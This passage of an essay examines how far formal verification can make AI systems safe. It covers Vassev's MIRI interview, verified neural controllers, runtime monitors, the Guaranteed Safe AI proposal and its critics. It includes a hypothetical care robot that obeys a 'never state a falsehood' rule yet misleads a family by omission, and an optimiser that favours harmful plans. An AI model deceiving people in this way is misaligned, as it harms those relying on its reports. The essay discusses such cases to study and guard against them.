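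Vassev also thought that researchers were neglecting "stabilization science". In this approach, an engineer chooses an operating point, such as a craft holding a steady position, and replaces the equations of motion near it with linear ones. Standard tests then show whether the linear system returns to that point after a small disturbance. Vassev hoped that linear models of the components would have small state spaces. A linear model of continuous motion still has infinitely many states, but the tests use algebra instead of searching through them.

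A linear model may be accurate only near the chosen point. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate −x + x³. Near zero the cubic term is tiny, so the linear model uses the rate −x, under which x returns to zero from any starting value. In the real system, x also returns to zero from 0.5, where the rate is −0.375, but from 2 the rate is +6 and x grows without limit. In an emergency, a spacecraft is likely to be far from its normal operating point. Even a stable craft can be unsafe, since it can hit an obstacle while returning to its intended position.

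*Verification of adaptive systems* (Pullum, Cui and colleagues, 2012), which Vassev co-wrote, combines these two methods with simulation, traditional verification and monitoring of the system in operation, and calls the combination "a complete approach". Monitoring is a sensible addition, and including it implies that the work before launch will miss something.

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at Liverpool, proposed a more selective remedy. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, he favoured layered designs in which separate modules make plans and a small "rational agent" above them picks one, with explicit reasons for its choice. Fisher expected formal verification of very large agents to be infeasible, so he wanted to keep the agent as small as possible, perhaps 100 or 1,000 rules instead of 100,000 nodes in a network.

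This could make it possible to prove that the agent never knowingly chooses a dangerous plan, but the proof wouldn't help if a lower layer wrongly labelled the plan safe. Even the small agent is hard to verify. For example, engineers may want to prove that a robot has at least an 80% chance of believing it has received a request and intending to reply within 30 seconds. Such a proof requires combining logics of probability, time, belief and intention, and Fisher said researchers had not yet studied such combinations in much detail.

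Klein described a design to Muehlhauser that relies less on the complex controller being correct. A simple, verified controller monitors it and takes over if the vehicle leaves its safe limits, for example to land a drone. The design requires a safe action to fall back on, and there may not be one. A spacecraft that shuts down its engine halfway through entering orbit may never reach orbit.

### Learned controllers

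Researchers can now verify some neural network controllers, which Vassev's readable machine "brain" did not cover. They verify the network together with the motion it controls. The checker starts with a region containing every possible initial position and speed, calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state reachable in the next time step, and repeats. If no region contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps.

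Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, check that a craft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. One test problem is spacecraft docking, with four state variables and a network that has two layers of 256 units and about 68,000 adjustable numbers. Another is a quadrotor drone, with 12 state variables and a network that has three layers of 64 units. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scalability "the central obstacle".

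Docking is a common test case. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a version in which a 12 kg craft approaches another in two dimensions. The four variables are the craft's relative position and velocity along each axis.

The calculated regions are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can build up. If each step made a region another 1% too wide and nothing shrank it again, it would be about 4,700 times too wide after 850 steps. It might then overlap an unsafe state that the craft could never reach, so a failed check doesn't show that the controller is dangerous. Calculating the regions exactly isn't always possible, because the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

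*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses failed checks to repair the controller. The controllers divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. When a check fails, the algorithm looks for a safer action in that cell. If it is already too late, as when a car is going too fast to brake before an obstacle, the algorithm looks for a safer action one step earlier. It repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, a car and two-dimensional docking, which takes more than 850 time steps.

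These proofs about learned behaviour go well beyond what Vassev could cite in 2014. But the controllers in both papers receive the vehicle's state directly, as a short list of numbers. A car looking for a school must first work out part of that state from camera images, and the proofs don't cover that step.

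## What does the interview imply for proving advanced AI safe?

Even if a machine could always perceive its surroundings correctly, engineers would still have to define which outcomes count as bad. Vassev told MIRI that engineers can formalise basically any property they can measure, quantify or describe as a function. He excluded human behaviour and principles "related to cultural differences, ethics, feelings". For example, he said current formal approaches can't express emotional bias as a meaningful state of a system.

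The specification gap is the difference between a formal requirement and what people want from a system. For example, an engineer could add a variable called "upset" to a model and make it true whenever someone raises their voice. A model checker would treat it like any other variable, but a proof about it wouldn't be a proof about anyone's feelings, because people shout at football matches and sit in silence when they are miserable.

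### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

A robot can provably meet a requirement and still do what the requirement was meant to prevent. In August 2014, MIRI discussed a tempting way to write a rule against deception: the machine never communicates anything it believes to be false. A care robot could follow this rule and still mislead the family of the woman it looks after. If her son asks whether she took her tablets, the robot could reply that she took them at eight, without adding that she vomited them up ten minutes later. The son then doesn't call the doctor because he thinks she has had her medicine.

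The proof gives no protection here because the requirement permits the harmful reply. The risk depends on how the machine chooses among the permitted plans. If 1% of them are harmful, a machine that picks one at random will do harm 1% of the time. But the harmful plans might score best on the machine's own goal, as leaving out bad news might if the robot's goal were to keep the family content. In that case, the more plans the machine compares, the more likely it is to pick a harmful one. If it draws 1,000 plans at random and takes the best, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%.

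### What MIRI thought proofs could do

When Muehlhauser told Vassev that no system can be 100% safe, he was restating MIRI's position. In October 2013, MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* gave two reasons for it. Nobody can be certain that a formal requirement captures everything that matters or that a complex proof contains no errors.

Its main examples come from cryptography. Michael Rabin's encryption system squares a message and keeps the remainder after division by a large number n. In 1979, Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break the system could also efficiently factor n, which mathematicians assume is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting something the attacker had chosen.

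A tiny example with n = 77 shows what happens. The attacker squares 10 and sends the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the user's machine returns 32, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 22 and looks for the largest number that divides both 22 and 77. This is 11, a factor of n, and anyone who knows the factors can read every message. (An answer of 10 or 67 would reveal nothing, so the attacker would try again.)

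Rabin's proof was correct, and the attack follows from it. He had shown how to turn any method of decrypting messages into a method of factoring n, so an attacker can factor n if a user will decrypt whatever the attacker sends. The formal requirement hadn't allowed for an attacker who could get messages decrypted.

As an example of a flawed proof, MIRI cited the four-page security proof of a 2007 digital signature scheme that other researchers broke two years later. Proof assistants have since made such errors a smaller worry than wrong requirements, because a short program can check every step of a proof but can't check in the same way whether a requirement is the right one.

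MIRI expected "friendliness", its word for an advanced AI having good effects, to be much harder to specify than ordinary safety or security. It said a friendly AI might work if people proved it correct and definitely wouldn't if they didn't. The examples support the first claim, but not the claim that an AI would definitely fail without a proof.

By August 2014, MIRI had turned this view into a research priority. It distinguished between work on how to show that a complex system meets its specification (verification) and work on what people should want from an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and what kind of agent could provide it (requirements). MIRI chose to work mostly on requirements because fewer people were working on them and because it thought this would improve its understanding of the whole problem.

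One of its problems concerned an AI that rewrites itself. Before switching to a new version, the AI might require a proof that the new version will act safely. If the new version also acts on proofs, the old one has to trust whatever the new one proves. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent system of the usual kind can't prove in general that its own theorems are true. The AI therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, at least not in this way, and a faster model checker wouldn't change that.

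Vassev's interview seems to have had little influence on this choice. MIRI's post cites Muehlhauser's interviews with Gerwin Klein and with Roger Schell, who discussed long-term computer security research, but not the one with Vassev. The missing citation is weak evidence on its own, but MIRI had also published its main point about specifications three months before the Vassev interview appeared.

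### Vassev on machines that change

In *Safe artificial intelligence and formal methods (position paper)*, Vassev (2016) explained how he thought formal methods could make AI safer and more reliable. He believed AI was growing stronger every day and would go beyond its inventors' intentions.

A year later, Vassev and Hinchey's *Adaptation to the Unforeseen* reused much of the interview but replaced the 99% figure with a vaguer claim of "considerably higher" safety. The paper also described how a machine's representation of its task can drift. If someone reads certain emails and then deletes them to keep the inbox tidy, a spam filter that learns from deletions may classify them as spam and start blocking similar ones. Similarly, an AI that improves its own hazard detection could stop detecting some hazards because its criteria have changed.

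Vassev and Hinchey wrote that "unforeseen behavior cannot be model-checked". Their own remedy, a fixed range of adaptation that only people can change, suggests that this claim is too strong. For example, a spam filter could learn anything as long as it never blocks a sender in the user's address book, and engineers could prove that it obeys this rule without predicting what it will learn. This rule can be specified precisely because an address book is a list, but a rule like "never block an important message" would run into the specification gap again.

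### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2015) argued that people shouldn't deploy an advanced AI without a very convincing argument that it is safe, and that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. An AI that learned human morality by trial and reward might be safe, he wrote, but it was hard to see how anyone could become sure enough to deploy it. But a rigorous argument for safety needs more than mathematics. A proof can show that a car stops in time if its brakes deliver a certain force, but someone has to measure the force they actually deliver.

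In 2023, Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed building provably safe systems from the hardware up. They would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then combine these into larger systems, which they would verify part by part.

The following year, both joined 15 other researchers in a broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Each component addresses a difficulty that Vassev had named.

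The world model addresses what Vassev called a "non-deterministic and open-world environment". Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. For Vassev's car, the model would include the possibility that a child runs into the road at any moment, without predicting whether one will.

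A safety proof that covers more hazards can require the car to drive more slowly. Suppose the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At Vassev's 20 mph, it needs about 7.5 metres to stop. If a child could step out from behind a parked van 2 metres ahead, engineers couldn't prove the car safe at that speed, and it would have to slow to about 9 mph. They could let it drive faster by assuming that no child will step out, but then the proof wouldn't cover a child who does.

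The model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the chance of an error in the model is at most ε per step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one step per second, a 99% guarantee for a year (about 31.5 million steps) requires ε to be no more than about 3 in 10 billion. Unlike Vassev's "99%", this guarantee specifies a time period, but it depends on a judgement about the world, ε, that the verifier can't supply.

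Ethics and feelings are a direct obstacle to writing the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. They acknowledge that even a rule against giving "harmful" advice is hard to write, because harm has disputed edge cases and depends on many facts about the world. A simpler substitute may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises for it, as with the robot that searched 1,000 plans.

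One of their intermediate levels uses logic for the overall rule and a neural network to recognise the human concepts in it. An engineer might then prove that the AI never enters a state the network labels harmful. This makes it possible to write a rule about harm, but the proof doesn't cover any harm the network fails to recognise, as with the school that the car didn't see. Learning people's preferences from data is also a problem because most kinds of data fit several different sets of preferences, however much data there is.

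The verifier addresses state explosion and the limited automation of proof. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted AI to search for proofs and a simple program to check them. If a full proof could not be found, they would accept a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. This resembles Vassev's suggestion to combine deductive and probabilistic guarantees. They also suggested training the proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the world it might harm. In practice, general-purpose models such as Claude now write proofs too.

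### What the critics say

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail from its own bugs, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk.

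These figures give a rough estimate of how much verification adds, a question Vassev didn't really answer. If each failure had a single cause, removing every software failure would have raised the success rate from 50% to 60%. For Muehlhauser's imaginary probe, which had a 70% chance of success without formal methods, removing the same share of failures would give 76%, well short of his 90%. The estimate is crude because a mission's software can also be designed to survive faults elsewhere.

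Omohundro had a good reply to Dickson's claim that guarantees about the physical world can only be rough and short-lived. He said that engineers already build bridges that stand for centuries. They have equations, tables of materials and rules for safe designs, and they know where their models hold. An AI that designs a bridge could attach a proof that it has followed the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

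But those engineers wanted their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to fall could search for a plan that satisfies every rule but has a weakness the rules don't mention. Omohundro accepts that current practice probably won't withstand powerful adversaries, and he wants proofs that cover every attack a specified class of adversaries could make. Rabin had a proof of roughly that kind, but Rivest's attacker was outside the class it covered.

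Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, scientists would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The synthesiser could largely rely on comparing sequences with a list, and proving that it does this correctly is quite feasible. The machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, or one fragment of a listed pathogen while another machine makes the rest.

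Even then, the buyer of a synthesiser has to know that it is the machine the proof describes. Dickson thinks this would take continuous, intrusive inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would help, because it would erase its secret keys if anyone tampered with it. The buyer could then tell if someone had altered the machine after it left the factory, but would still depend on inspectors to find out if it had been built wrongly.

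Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on random inputs, is not hostile to formal methods. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that even a small language model, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large to verify usefully. The spacecraft-docking network that researchers verified in 2026 had about 68,000 adjustable numbers, so a model with three billion is about 44,000 times larger. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof but could make it irrelevant. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1.

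There are two ways around this. Tegmark described one in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted its method as Python code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He called this a toy example, and unlike most of a language model's abilities, addition has a short, exact definition. The other way is to leave the network unverified and check its output. An untrusted AI could propose a program or an action along with a proof that it is safe, and a trusted checker would have to accept the proof before the program was run or the action taken.

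That second route raises another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections, that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time analysing threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage because other people can then look for mistakes.

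They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate enough models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every plan that might work, not just the one plan an attacker needs to understand.

Finally, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verified software can replace powerful AI agents, because it would be worse at the tasks machine learning does best and because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. A checker would block unsafe actions only for people who chose to use one. Tegmark's answer is to ban AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds. Sound proofs would not settle whether governments could enforce such a ban.

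### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources above is the research area that Dalrymple (2023) set out for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. He proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs so that powerful AI systems would interact with the real world as intended. *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Tegmark and Omohundro's paper among the works that shaped the area.

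In August 2026, ARIA moved this area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, keeping its whole remit. ARIA says the change affected no active funding. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems they control. Several theory projects have closed. The active ones include one at Oxford on certifying AI agents and one at York led by Radu Calinescu, whose medical alarm example showed how a proof depends on estimated failure rates.

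ARIA is inviting applications for work on cybersecurity. This is close to what Omohundro said he mainly wanted. In a reply to another commenter on Dickson's post, he said he wanted to use proof for "much more mundane things" than detecting dangerous thoughts in a neural network. Software is also where a formal model can most closely match the system it describes. Secure infrastructure would limit what a hostile AI could do, but it wouldn't make the AI safe.

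### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped much with models and specifications. The prediction about proofs has come true, as the AI-written proofs for the Signal protocol show. This largely removes one of Vassev's obstacles, the limited automation of deductive verification, at least for software that people can specify. It also eases state explosion by making deductive proof an easier alternative to model checking.

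When proofs take little effort to produce, the specification becomes the main thing for people to check. If a careful reader manages 100 lines an hour, the 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions behind the Signal proofs would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Nobody has to read the proofs, which would take more than 30 years at the same rate.

Those six weeks matter because an AI can satisfy a careless specification with very little effort. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list and requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is trivial. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Almost any test would expose this mistake in a sorting program, but a similar mistake in a rule about deception might stay hidden until someone's son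 fails to call a doctor.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two candidates disagree. For the care robot, it might compare "never state a falsehood" with "never leave the family with a false belief about her health" and find the case of the lost tablets. It might also find a case in which the woman asks the robot to keep a diagnosis to itself and her son then asks how she is. Some families would want the robot to tell him, and others would be appalled if it did. Vassev listed cultural differences among the things engineers can't formalise, and here they would first need to decide whose answer to write down.
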